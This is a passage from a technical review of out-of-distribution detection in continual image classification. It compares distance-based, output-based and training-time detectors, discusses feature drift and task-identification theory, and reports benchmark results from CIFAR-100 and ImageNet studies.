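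where $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ measures the spread of the new images around their own class means. As long as the feature extractor stays the same, this gives exactly the matrix that the system would have obtained from all the data at once. It needs no old images.

Lee and colleagues weight the covariance by class count instead of sample count. When class $C+1$ arrives, the old matrix gets a weight of $C/(C+1)$ and the new class gets $1/(C+1)$. The two rules give the same result when all classes have the same number of images. If ten classes have 500 images each and the eleventh has 50, the eleventh contributes 9.1% of the covariance under their rule and 1.0% under pooling by sample count. Weighting by class count gives small classes more influence, but their covariance is harder to estimate.

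Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, use features from a frozen pre-trained network and pool the covariance estimates, weighted by sample count. They mix 90% of the pooled covariance with 10% of a matrix that has equal spread in every direction, because a covariance estimated from limited data can be unstable to invert. The class means take 15 kilobytes per five-class task, and the covariance matrix, which all tasks share, takes 1.18 megabytes in total. Keeping all 500 feature vectors per class would take 7.7 megabytes per task.

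A simpler option is to keep the covariance fixed. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) computes it from the initial model's classes and adds only means for later classes. This works if new classes vary in roughly the same directions as the old ones. If they do not, ordinary members of a new class may seem far from its mean.

Lee and colleagues also used the distances to classify images as new classes arrived. They trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, then added the other half one at a time without retraining the feature extractor. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy on the original classes against accuracy on the new ones. Mahalanobis distance scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means and 32.7% for a softmax head retrained with a small buffer. The result supports the incremental update only when the feature extractor is fixed.

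### Nearest neighbours, ViM, SHE and OpenMax

Other detectors replace the means and covariance with different statistics.

k-nearest neighbours (kNN) stores the feature vectors themselves and averages the distances to the $k$ nearest ones, $x_1^*, \dots, x_k^*$:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h(x) - h(x_i^*) \rVert$$

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but its scores depend on which examples are stored. In the formula given by Gupta and colleagues, the detector searches only the latest training set. Without a buffer, this set contains no old classes, so an old-class image can only have neighbours from other classes. Adding the buffer helps, but it holds so few examples of each old class that an old-class image will usually be farther from its nearest neighbours than a new-class image is, and so will look less familiar.

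ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside them. This leftover part, $r(x)$, is usually larger for unfamiliar inputs. ViM scales its length by a factor $\alpha$ and treats the result as the logit of an extra class, which is equivalent to the score

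$$S(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

The first term is the energy score, so recency bias can still affect ViM.

For each class, SHE (simplified Hopfield energy) stores the average features of the correctly classified training images. Its score is the inner product of the input's features and the stored average for the predicted class, so a wrong prediction means the score uses the wrong average.

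OpenMax stores the average logits of each class instead of its average features. It also fits a Weibull distribution, a statistical model of extreme values, to the largest distances between the class's training examples and that average. When an input lies unusually far from the averages of its most likely classes, OpenMax lowers the logits of those classes and moves the difference to an extra "unknown" class. A continual learner's head gains outputs with each task, so old averages lack entries for the new classes until the system extends or recomputes them.

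| Detector | What it stores | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One mean per class and a shared covariance | New means and an updated covariance |
| kNN | Individual feature vectors | Vectors from the new classes |
| ViM | The main directions of variation and a scaling factor | New directions and a new factor, covering old and new classes |
| SHE | One average feature vector per class | Averages for the new classes |
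| OpenMax | Average logits and a distance model per class | Both for the new classes, plus longer averages for the old ones |

These are the minimum updates, and for a changing network they are not enough.

### How feature drift makes statistics stale

Suppose a detector stores a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a class described by a single feature. Later training shifts the class's actual mean to 3.5, but the stored mean stays at 2.0. A typical member now lies three standard deviations from the stored mean, so the detector flags it as out-of-distribution even though the network may still classify it correctly.

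Detector limits set to accept 95% of the original class would run from 1.02 to 2.98. If the spread stays the same, only about 15% of the class now falls within them. An unknown image with a feature value of 2.1 is well within these limits, so the detector accepts it even though the class has moved away from that area. Drift can therefore cause both false alarms and missed OOD inputs.

Classification can still be correct under the same drift. Suppose a second class has a stored mean of 8.0. An image at 3.5 is still much closer to 2.0 than to 8.0, so assigning it to the nearest stored mean gives the right class. Detection also depends on how near that mean is, so good classification accuracy with old means is not enough to show that they are accurate enough for detection.

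Distance scores can also get worse without drift. Each score uses the nearest class mean, so if the covariance stays fixed, adding another mean can only make an input look more familiar or leave its score unchanged. In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) use the term "manifold crowding" for a related effect, in which new classes fill parts of the feature space that used to separate known classes from OOD inputs. Over five CIFAR-10 tasks, the median distance from OOD inputs to the nearest known features fell by about 28%, although the features of old tasks changed little by the researchers' measure. Putting the distances for each task on a common scale lowered the average AUROC by 0.76 points.

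ElAraby and colleagues also compared continual learners by how much their features had drifted. Drift correlated strongly with the loss of classification accuracy (0.88) but only weakly with the loss of detection performance (0.365, p = 0.27). Drift could still harm stored statistics. The reported p-value corresponds to only about 11 learners, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Their measure of drift, centred kernel alignment, also ignores any rotation of the whole feature space, which would preserve the relations between images but put every stored mean in the wrong place.

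Gupta and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax scored far below simple output-based detectors in almost all settings. Part of this gap probably comes from feature drift, which made the stored class means outdated. After each task, they added statistics for the new classes and updated the covariance, but they did not recompute the old means. They took this procedure from Lee and colleagues, who had assumed a fixed feature extractor, and applied it to learners that keep training theirs. They could have re-estimated the old means from the buffer of 2,000 images that many of the learners had.

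### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to recompute the statistics by running the buffered images through the current network. With 2,000 images for 100 classes, each class has 20. In the one-dimensional example, a mean from 20 images would typically be off by about 0.11, compared with 1.5 for the stale mean. Besides storing the buffer, this requires one pass over it after each task. However, the network has trained repeatedly on the buffered images, so their features may cluster more tightly than those of new images from the same classes. A covariance computed from them would then be too small and make ordinary test images look too distant.

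Another approach is to train the network so that features move less, which distillation can do indirectly. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) adds a loss that compares distances between images in the old network with those in the new one, using each class's covariance from the old network. This encourages each class's spread to keep its shape. The loss uses the current task's images, so it affects old classes only indirectly, and the stability-plasticity dilemma limits how strong the loss can be.

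Constraining features can also harm detection. *Evolving from Unknown to Known* (2025) studies networks that assign each class a fixed target position in feature space and reserve others for future classes. Pushing known classes away from the reserved positions helps preserve old knowledge, but unknown images then tend to fall into narrow gaps between the known classes. The paper's method instead leaves the reserved positions out of the training objective and encourages unknown images to occupy the wider open space.

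If each task has its own protected parameters, its features don't change, so its stored statistics stay valid. For example, *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to protect small task-specific modules in a frozen network. But when the system doesn't know which task an input belongs to, it has to compute features and scores for several tasks.

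Freezing the whole feature extractor eliminates drift. The means stay correct, the pooled covariance is exact, and learned vectors, such as the keys that select prompts in some pre-trained models, can serve as stored prototypes. However, the features cannot adapt, so classes that have similar features in the original network will remain hard to separate. Crowding can still occur as the number of classes grows.

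### Estimating drift without old images

If old images are unavailable, a learner can estimate how far the old means have moved. Semantic drift compensation, a method from 2020, uses the current task's images for this. It passes them through the network before and after training and records how far each image's features move. The estimated shift of an old class is a weighted average of these movements:

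$$\hat{\mu}_c = \mu_c + \sum_i w_{ic}\left(h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right)$$

The weights $w_{ic}$ add up to one for each class and are larger for images that were close to the old mean. If the current task's images near 2.0 move by 1.2 on average, the corrected mean in the earlier example is 3.2. This is 0.3 from the true centre, compared with 1.5 for the stale mean. The estimate will be poor if no new images lie near the old class or if the nearby images move differently from it.

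*EFC++* (2025) shows how much more accurate class statistics could help. It protects old classes by training on features drawn from their stored means and covariances. The table below gives its classification accuracy on a subset of ImageNet with different versions of the statistics. The rows with true statistics use old data that the learner would not normally have.

| Means | Covariances | 10 steps | 20 steps |
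|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Never updated | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Estimated | Never updated | 53.9% | 40.9% |
| True | Never updated | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| True | True | 55.7% | 50.1% |

With 20 steps, using the true means raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but using estimated means raised it by only 1.8. Adding the true covariances made almost no difference. Covariances may matter more for detection, because the Mahalanobis score uses them to turn each deviation into a distance.

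*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) compares the maintained means of 90 old CIFAR-100 classes with their true means under the final network. Its method leaves a smaller average gap between the two than the earlier methods AdaGauss and LDC. Research on such estimates usually aims to improve classification. To test whether the corrections help detection, researchers would need to use the corrected means and covariances in a Mahalanobis score and measure its AUROC on OOD inputs.

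### Why iCaRL suits distance scores

Mahalanobis distance performed best with iCaRL in the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues. Its AUROC was 12% higher than with a model trained on all current and earlier data at every step, although that model classified far more accurately. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training based on class templates may favour distance-based detectors.

The templates are iCaRL's class means, so iCaRL's classifier and the detector both depend on compact, well-separated classes. iCaRL's buffer and distillation should also limit drift. On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, its average forgetting was 11.5%, the lowest among the continual learners, compared with 37.1% for plain replay. Distillation alone does not explain this, since LwF also uses it and had average forgetting of 37.9%.

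The jointly trained model may also have been a weak standard of comparison for this detector. It is trained on all the old data again, but the features of old classes can still shift. If the researchers also left its stored means for old classes unchanged, those means could have become outdated even though the model still classified old classes well.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the templates, because iCaRL used a learning rate of 2.0, while most other learners used 0.1, and its weight decay also differed. A clearer test would use the same training settings for every learner and recompute each one's means after each task, including those of the jointly trained model.

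## Training the network to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Output-based and statistics-based detectors are limited to the logits and features that the continual learner produces. Training-time methods change those logits and features, but this can lower accuracy on the known classes.

### Adding a detection loss

Many training-time methods add a separation term $L_{\text{sep}}$ to the classification loss. To use one with a continual learner, Gupta and colleagues leave the learner's own loss intact and add the separation term to it. For a learner with a replay buffer, the total is

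$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{buffer}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{sep}}(\theta)$$

The first two terms make up the replay loss, and the factor $\lambda$ sets how much the separation term counts. All three terms depend on the same weights, so a training step that lowers one can raise another.

Suppose a network learned to recognise foxes in an early task. It now trains on vehicles and on outlier images, which belong to none of the known classes. One outlier shows a jackal, which the network classifies as a fox with probability 0.9. The separation term lowers the fox logit for this image. Because jackals and foxes share pointed ears and fur, the same step lowers the fox logit for real foxes. In ordinary training, hundreds of fox images would correct this, but a continual learner may have only 20 in its buffer, or none.

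Conversely, a penalty that keeps the network close to its old outputs can prevent it from lowering the fox logit for the jackal. Gupta and colleagues warn that too many constraints can upset the balance between stability and plasticity.

### Outlier Exposure, LogitNorm and PixMix

In a training step, the network turns images into logits, a loss function compares the logits with the correct labels, and the result determines how the weights change. Three common methods act at different points in this step.

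| Method | Where it acts | Extra images |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | On the training images, before they reach the network | Fractals |
| LogitNorm | On the logits, before the classification loss | None |
| Outlier Exposure | In the loss, as an added term | Outlier images |

**Outlier Exposure** trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over all $C$ known classes when it receives an outlier image. The added term is the average over the outliers of

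$$L_{\text{sep}}(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \log p_c(x)$$

With four classes, the loss is 1.39 if every class has a probability of 0.25, and 3.46 if one class has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. The probability each class gets in an even spread changes with every task, from 0.1 with ten classes to 0.01 with a hundred.

The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/C$, so training lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above $1/C$ and raises those of classes below it. Suppose a network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 for two old classes and 0.80 and 0.10 for two new ones. The slopes are then −0.20, −0.20, 0.55 and −0.15, so the main effect is to lower the logit of one new class. Recency bias makes such confident assignments to new classes common. Outlier Exposure may therefore counteract part of the bias, at least for images that resemble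 the outliers.

**LogitNorm** divides the logits by their overall length before computing the classification loss:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\tau\,\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the scale. In ordinary training, a network can lower its loss by making all its logits larger. For an image of the first class, changing the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) lowers the loss from 0.066 to 0.003, although their proportions stay the same. This growth in the logits contributes to overconfidence, including on unfamiliar inputs. With LogitNorm, the two sets of logits have the same loss, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the proportions.

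**PixMix** combines training images with fractals, which are complex computer-generated patterns, and keeps the original labels, so the network has to recognise the class despite the added structure. It adds no separate detection loss, and the learner trains on the mixed images as usual. Gupta and colleagues apply PixMix to both new and replayed images.

### The effect on accuracy and detection

Gupta and colleagues combined the three methods with six continual learners. Replay, iCaRL and LwF appeared in earlier sections. The other three work as follows:

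- ER-ACE is a form of replay that computes the loss on new images over the new classes only, so that learning them does not push down the logits of old classes.
- BiC, short for bias correction, uses stored examples to learn a scale and a shift that bring the logits of new classes into line with those of old ones.
- DynamicER adds a new feature extractor for each task and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

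The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. Each cell has the AIA followed by the AUROC. The second column shows percentages, and the others show changes from it in percentage points. MSP served as the familiarity score, and classes from later tasks served as OOD inputs. Gupta and colleagues used 300,000 outlier images for Outlier Exposure. If some of these images resemble classes from later tasks, the detection results for Outlier Exposure may be too favourable.

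| Learner | No detection training | LogitNorm | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data so far | 76.3 / 74.5 | +0.1 / +1.4 | −3.7 / +2.4 | +1.0 / +2.0 |
| Replay | 54.4 / 64.8 | +2.4 / +3.7 | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 / 65.5 | 0.0 / +0.6 | −6.5 / +0.6 | −2.1 / +0.3 |
| BiC | 62.0 / 64.7 | −24.3 / +2.2 | −6.2 / +7.4 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 / 62.8 | −16.5 / −0.4 | −32.8 / −7.6 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
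| LwF | 45.6 / 61.3 | −3.1 / −0.8 | −19.3 / −2.0 | +1.7 / +3.0 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 / 58.3 | +0.1 / +0.6 | +6.9 / +2.5 | +4.4 / +1.6 |

Each figure is an average over three class orders. Without detection training, the standard deviation of the six learners' AIA across these orders was 1.3 to 2.3 points. Much smaller changes, such as replay's 0.3-point drop with Outlier Exposure, may be due to chance. The drops for iCaRL and BiC are far too large to be due to chance.

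Outlier Exposure had the most varied effects. It raised the AUROC of replay by 6.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but it made iCaRL much worse at both classification and detection. The model trained on all data so far also lost 3.7 points of accuracy, so some of the loss is not specific to continual learning. The result for LwF is harder to interpret because Gupta and colleagues also lowered its learning rate when they added Outlier Exposure.

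The changes alone can give a misleading picture of which combination is best. With Outlier Exposure, BiC lost more accuracy than replay, but it had started from a higher level and ended slightly better on both measures, with an AIA of 55.9% and an AUROC of 72.1%, compared with 54.1% and 71.7% for replay. DynamicER reached the highest AIA of any combination with a training-time method, 66.5%, but its AUROC of 60.8% was lower than that of replay with no detection training.

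Gupta and colleagues expected methods that do not use outlier data to work fairly easily with most continual learners. PixMix largely did, but LogitNorm reduced accuracy in BiC, iCaRL and LwF, and the losses in BiC and iCaRL were severe. These three learners all use distillation, and no other learner lost accuracy with LogitNorm. Normalisation may interfere with distillation if the old and new networks' outputs are on different scales. BiC may have a further problem, because a shift that corrects logits on one scale can be far too large or too small on another. Gupta and colleagues did not test either explanation.

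PixMix improved both measures for every learner except ER-ACE, which lost some accuracy. One possible reason is that random mixing adds variety to the few stored images of old classes, which the network would otherwise see repeatedly with little change. This can't be the whole explanation, because LwF stores no images and also improved. For BiC, the choice between PixMix and Outlier Exposure depends on the application. PixMix gives an AIA of 63.2% and an AUROC of 67.9%, while Outlier Exposure gives an AUROC 4.2 points higher but an AIA 7.3 points lower.

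The number of tasks changes some of these results. With 20 tasks, PixMix raised iCaRL's AIA by 7.6 points and its AUROC by 5.1, but lowered ER-ACE's AIA by 4.6 and its AUROC by 0.8. LogitNorm lowered LwF's accuracy by 2.5 points with 5 tasks and by 7.5 with 20. Outlier Exposure had a more stable effect on Replay. It raised AUROC by 6.8 to 6.9 points in all three sequences, while AIA rose by 0.8 points with 5 tasks and fell by 1.1 with 20.

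Training also changes how well other familiarity scores work. Outlier Exposure brought every tested detector above an AUROC of 70% on replay and BiC, and particularly helped ReAct and DICE. PixMix improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by 5% to 10%. Even with this training, simple output-based scores outperformed the more complex detectors overall.

### A separate head for detection

Miao and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping detection training away from the continual learner. After each task, their procedure is:

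1. Train the continual learner as usual.
2. Freeze its feature extractor and its classification head.
3. Add a detection head that receives the same features and has one output per known class.
4. Train only this head for ten passes over the training data, using the chosen training-time method.
5. At test time, take the predicted class from the classification head and the familiarity score from the detection head.

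The next task starts from the original learner, without the changes made for detection, so those changes cannot lower accuracy now or later in the sequence.

LogitNorm affects accuracy differently in the two designs. In the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, it lowered BiC's AIA from 62.0% to 37.8%. Miao and colleagues also tested BiC on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, but used LogitNorm to train a detection head, and AIA stayed at 61.7%. This head raised AUROC to 70.6%, from 66.7% for MSP on the original head. Part of that gain may come from the choice of score, since energy on the original head already reached 69.8%. AUROC is not comparable between the two benchmarks because Miao and colleagues used different datasets as OOD inputs.

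Freezing the learner also limits what detection training can achieve. If an unfamiliar image and a known class have almost the same features, no new head can separate them reliably. Detection training also cannot improve classification when the learner is frozen, whereas PixMix improved it for most learners when it changed the whole network. The detection head may also score an image as familiar because it resembles one class, while the classification head assigns it to another.

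### Bi-directional Energy Regularization

Miao and colleagues designed a method for the detection head that targets both effects of recency bias. Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER) lowers the scores of unfamiliar images that resemble new classes and raises the scores of old-class images. It needs no outlier dataset, because it makes its own training examples by mixing images:

1. Take two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ from different new classes and mix them pixel by pixel, $\bar{x} = \beta x_i + (1-\beta)x_j$, with a random $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The result lies between the two classes, and BER treats it as a pseudo-OOD image.
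2. Train the detection head to give real new-class images an energy score above an upper margin $m_{\text{high}}$, and pseudo-OOD images a score below a lower margin $m_{\text{low}}$.
3. Mix a new-class image $x$ with an old-class image $m$ from the replay buffer, $\bar{m} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)m$. BER treats this result as an additional old-class image.
4. Train the head to give these images a score above $m_{\text{high}}$ too.
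5. Combine both losses with the ordinary classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$.

With $S$ as the energy score, the intended losses are averages of the following terms:

$$L_{\text{n}} = \max(0,\, m_{\text{high}} - S(x))^2 + \max(0,\, S(\bar{x}) - m_{\text{low}})^2$$

$$L_{\text{o}} = \max(0,\, m_{\text{high}} - S(\bar{m}))^2$$

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.1\,(L_{\text{n}} + L_{\text{o}})$$

Suppose the margins are 20 and 10. A new-class image that scores 17 adds a penalty of 9, and a pseudo-OOD image that scores 14 adds 16. Once the scores reach 20 and 10, both penalties are zero and no longer push the scores apart.

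BER does not make pseudo-OOD images from old classes. Miao and colleagues explain that the buffer holds the most typical images of each old class, which lie near the class's centre in feature space. Treating mixtures of these images as unfamiliar would shrink the region that the detector accepts for that class, and old-class images already tend to score too low.

The equations in the 2024 preprint only partly match this description. They use energy in its usual form, which is low for familiar inputs. The equation for old classes correctly lowers their energy, but the one for new classes raises the energy of real images and lowers that of pseudo-OOD images, the reverse of what the text describes. Changing the signs alone would leave a wide overlap, because the preprint's margins of −5 for known images and −27 for pseudo-OOD images would then require a familiarity score of at least 5 for known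 images and at most 27 for pseudo-OOD images. Swapping the margins as well would produce the intended gap. Miao and colleagues have released their code, and anyone reimplementing BER should check it rather than copy the equations.

The amount of mixing for old classes is also surprisingly small. The preprint sets $\lambda$ to 0.002, so by its formula the new image contributes only 0.2% of the mixture. This changes a pixel by at most about half a unit on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the extra images are almost identical to those in the buffer. Any benefit probably comes from raising the scores of stored old-class images rather than from the greater variety that Miao and colleagues give as a reason for mixing.

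Miao and colleagues tested BER with only the new-class loss, only the old-class loss, and both. The table shows the results for iCaRL on CIFAR-100. The averages cover six OOD datasets. These include CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-100, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

| Version | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
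| Energy on the original head | 70.4% | 83.7% | 70.7% | 86.6% |
| New-class loss only | 72.6% | 81.0% | 71.3% | 89.9% |
| Old-class loss only | 71.9% | 81.7% | 70.8% | 88.7% |
| Both | 74.2% | 78.9% | 71.6% | 91.6% |

The separate AUROC gains of 2.2 and 1.6 points add up to the combined gain of 3.8, which supports the idea that the two losses correct different errors. The improvement was much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so mixing known images helped least with unfamiliar images that closely resemble the known ones.

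The comparison does not isolate the detection head's contribution, because the first version uses the original head. The contribution is probably small, because with iCaRL, a detection head trained with LogitNorm reached an average AUROC of 70.4%, about the same as energy on the original head.

BER had the highest average AUROC for all four learners on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, a dataset of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its lead over the best alternative was 0.1 to 0.9 points. In the journal version, published in March 2026, Miao and colleagues describe their results on the benchmark as state of the art. Since the same researchers designed the method and the benchmark, an independent test would be useful, especially with classes from later tasks as OOD inputs.

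### Evidential learning

An earlier approach trains the network to estimate the evidence for each class. *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a continual version called CEDL. It replaces the softmax function with an exponential, so the evidence for class $c$ is $e_c = e^{f_c(x)}$. CEDL derives two measures of uncertainty from the total strength of the prediction, $A = \sum_c (e_c + 1)$.

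Vacuity measures a lack of evidence and equals $C/A$. Dissonance measures conflict and is high when several classes have similar amounts of evidence. An example with four classes shows the difference. Its zeros are approximate, since an exponential is never exactly zero.

| Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | Strong evidence for one class |
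| (8, 8, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Strong evidence for two competing classes |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | No evidence for any class |

CEDL uses vacuity to detect OOD inputs, with high vacuity indicating an unfamiliar input. Its training loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{evidence}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{wrong}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{distil}}$$

The first part of the loss is the evidence loss. For an image of class $y$, it is $\log A - \log(e_y + 1)$, which is small when nearly all the evidence supports the correct class. The second part reduces evidence for wrong classes. After the first task, Aguilar and colleagues apply this part only to the new classes, so it does not remove evidence for old ones. The third part is distillation from the previous network. CEDL also replays 20 stored images per class and corrects recency bias by adjusting the weights of the head.

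Because the evidence is $e^{f_c(x)}$, the total strength is $A = C + \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$. The energy score at a temperature of 1 is the logarithm of the summed evidence. With a fixed number of classes, vacuity therefore falls whenever energy rises, and the two scores rank inputs in the same order when they use the same logits. Any advantage over the energy detector must come from how CEDL trains the network or corrects its logits.

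Aguilar and colleagues tested CEDL on CIFAR-100, with classes from later tasks as OOD inputs. They compared it with output-based detectors applied to a similar continual learner trained with an ordinary classification loss. He and Zhu's bias-correcting method had the highest AUROC among the output-based detectors.

| Method | Tasks | AIA | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10 | 63.9% | 60.9% | 91.3% |
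| He and Zhu's detector | 10 | 63.9% | 62.5% | 91.1% |
| CEDL | 10 | 63.2% | 64.4% | 85.9% |
| Energy | 5 | 68.0% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| He and Zhu's detector | 5 | 68.0% | 67.2% | 90.0% |
| CEDL | 5 | 66.3% | 72.4% | 76.1% |

With five tasks, CEDL's AUROC was 5.2 points higher than that of He and Zhu's detector, and its AIA was 1.7 points lower than the ordinary learner's. With ten tasks, both differences were smaller.

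Most of the improvement came from the latest classes. After the first of five tasks, CEDL had an FPR95 of 52.1%, compared with 85.7% for He and Zhu's detector. By the fourth task, its FPR95 for the latest classes had risen to 73.2%. For old classes it was 89.8%, only slightly better than 92.6% for He and Zhu's detector. CEDL therefore accepted about nine in ten unfamiliar images when its threshold was low enough to accept 95% of old-class images.

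Dissonance alone did little better than guessing. Its AUROC was 55.7% with ten tasks and 57.0% with five. Combining it with vacuity improved the separation of old and unfamiliar classes for some weightings. However, Aguilar and colleagues compared these weightings on the test data, so the improvement may not hold on new data.

Neither Miao and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues included CEDL in their benchmarks. Its reported advantage therefore comes only from one dataset and a comparison with output-based detectors. A direct comparison with BER would need to measure accuracy as well as detection, because CEDL trains the whole network and BER leaves the classifier unchanged.

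## One detector per task, and the link to task identification

Most of the detectors described so far compare an input with all known classes at once. Another design gives each task its own head, trained both to classify that task's inputs and to give low familiarity scores to all other inputs. At test time, the system runs an input through every head and assigns it to the task whose head gives the highest familiarity score. OOD detection is then part of classification, because the system uses it to identify the input's task.

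### Splitting a prediction into task and class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, gave this design its theoretical basis. If class $c$ belongs to task $k$, its probability is a product:

$$P(c \mid x) = P(c \mid x, k)\,P(k \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability of the class if the input belongs to task $k$, and the second is the probability that the input belongs to that task. These products would normally be summed over all tasks, but each class belongs to only one task, so the other terms are zero.

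Suppose an image shows a fox. The head that learned foxes gives this class a probability of 0.9, and the system gives that head's task a probability of 0.8, so the fox class gets 0.72. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln 0.72 = -\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.8 = 0.1054 + 0.2231 = 0.3285$$

The total loss is about 0.329 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Even a perfect prediction within the task would leave a loss of 0.223 from task identification. In task-incremental learning, the task label is given, so the second factor is 1 and this part of the loss is zero.

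### From task identification to detection

Let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that task $k$'s detector accepts input $x$. The theory requires this detector to reject inputs from all other learned tasks. Kim and colleagues later called this closed-world OOD detection, although these inputs are ID for the system as a whole.

A system that identifies tasks well always provides good closed-world detectors, because its probability for task $k$ can serve as $q_k$. If the system gives the correct task a probability of 0.8, that task's detector accepts the input with probability 0.8 and every other detector accepts it with probability at most 0.2, so no detector's loss exceeds 0.223.

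The reverse also holds. Dividing each acceptance probability by the sum of all of them gives task probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{q_k(x)}{\sum_i q_i(x)}$$

Suppose three detectors accept an input with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the correct one. The correct task gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, a loss of 0.288. Kim and colleagues proved an upper limit for this loss. If detector $i$ has a loss of $\delta_i$ and the input belongs to task $k$,

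$$-\ln P(k \mid x) \le e^{\delta_k} \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\delta_i}\right)$$

In the example, the limit is 0.444. It approaches zero as the detectors become perfect, but it grows with the number of tasks. With 20 detectors that each give the right answer a probability of 0.95, the correct task gets a probability of only 0.95/1.9 = 0.5. The system still chooses it, because each of the other 19 tasks gets less than 0.03, but the loss rises to 0.693.

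These results explain why good within-task prediction and good OOD detection are called "necessary and sufficient" for class-incremental learning. Good performance on both is sufficient because low losses in both guarantee a low total loss, and necessary because the total is the sum of its two parts, so neither part can exceed it. Any classifier with a low class-incremental loss therefore contains good closed-world detectors, even if nobody designed it to have them.

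The theorems assume that every input belongs to exactly one class and one task, and that every test input comes from a learned task. If a later batch contains more images of a known class, the analysis treats them as extra data for the old task. "Good" refers to cross-entropy, not to accuracy or AUROC. The theorems describe a finished model and give no method for training one. The 2022 paper uses the general term OOD detection, but in their 2023 extension Kim and colleagues specify that ordinary class-incremental learning requires only closed-world OOD detection.

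### Why learning each task well is not enough

In *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) asked whether any training procedure can produce such a model. They call class-incremental learning learnable if some algorithm's error on all tasks so far approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow. A continual learner has only the current task's data, so it can minimise its error only on that task. They proved that low error on each task separately does not guarantee low error on all tasks together.

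A system can pick the wrong task even when each head detects OOD inputs perfectly. Suppose one head scores images from its own task 3 and all others 1, while a second head scores its own images 9 and all others 5. Each head has an AUROC of 100% for separating its own images from the rest, and both may classify their own images perfectly. But an image from the first task scores 3 with its own head and 5 with the other, so a system that picks the task with the highest score gets it wrong. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) also warns that heads trained in isolation can give outputs of different magnitudes even when each detects OOD inputs perfectly.

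Kim and colleagues showed that class-incremental learning is learnable if OOD detection is learnable and learning a new task does not damage the models of earlier tasks. For the first condition, they rely on a 2022 proof by Fang and colleagues. The result applies only to offline learning with clear boundaries between tasks. It describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so it does not predict how well a system will do with 500 images per class.

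### Protecting each task's parameters

Hard attention masks, a 2018 method known as HAT, can meet the second assumption. For each task, HAT learns a number $e_i$ for every neuron and converts it into a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$a_i = \sigma(s\,e_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and a large $s$ pushes nearly every value close to 0 or 1. The network multiplies each neuron's output by its mask value, so a task uses only the neurons whose value is near 1. When the network trains on a later task, HAT multiplies the gradient of the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ by

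$$1 - \min(a_i^{\text{old}}, a_j^{\text{old}})$$

where $a^{\text{old}}$ is the largest mask value that any earlier task gave the neuron. If earlier tasks used both neurons, the factor is 0 and the weight cannot change. If they left one of them unused, the weight can change without affecting them, because their masks switch that neuron off. The supply of free neurons shrinks with every task, so HAT also penalises each task for using new ones.

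HAT was designed for task-incremental learning, where the task label selects the mask. To use it without labels, Kim and colleagues ran each input with every task's mask and chose the highest output. They also replaced ordinary training with CSI, which rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats every rotation as a new class, so a task with ten classes has 40 outputs. The rotated images serve as unfamiliar examples, so CSI needs no data from other tasks. Kim and colleagues tried both changes with SupSup as well, which selects a separate subset of weights for each task from a fixed network.

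The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. DER++ was the best replay method in the comparison. The AUROC is computed with one task's images as familiar and those of the other nine tasks as unfamiliar, then averaged over tasks.

| Learner | Accuracy within the task | Per-task AUROC | Final accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
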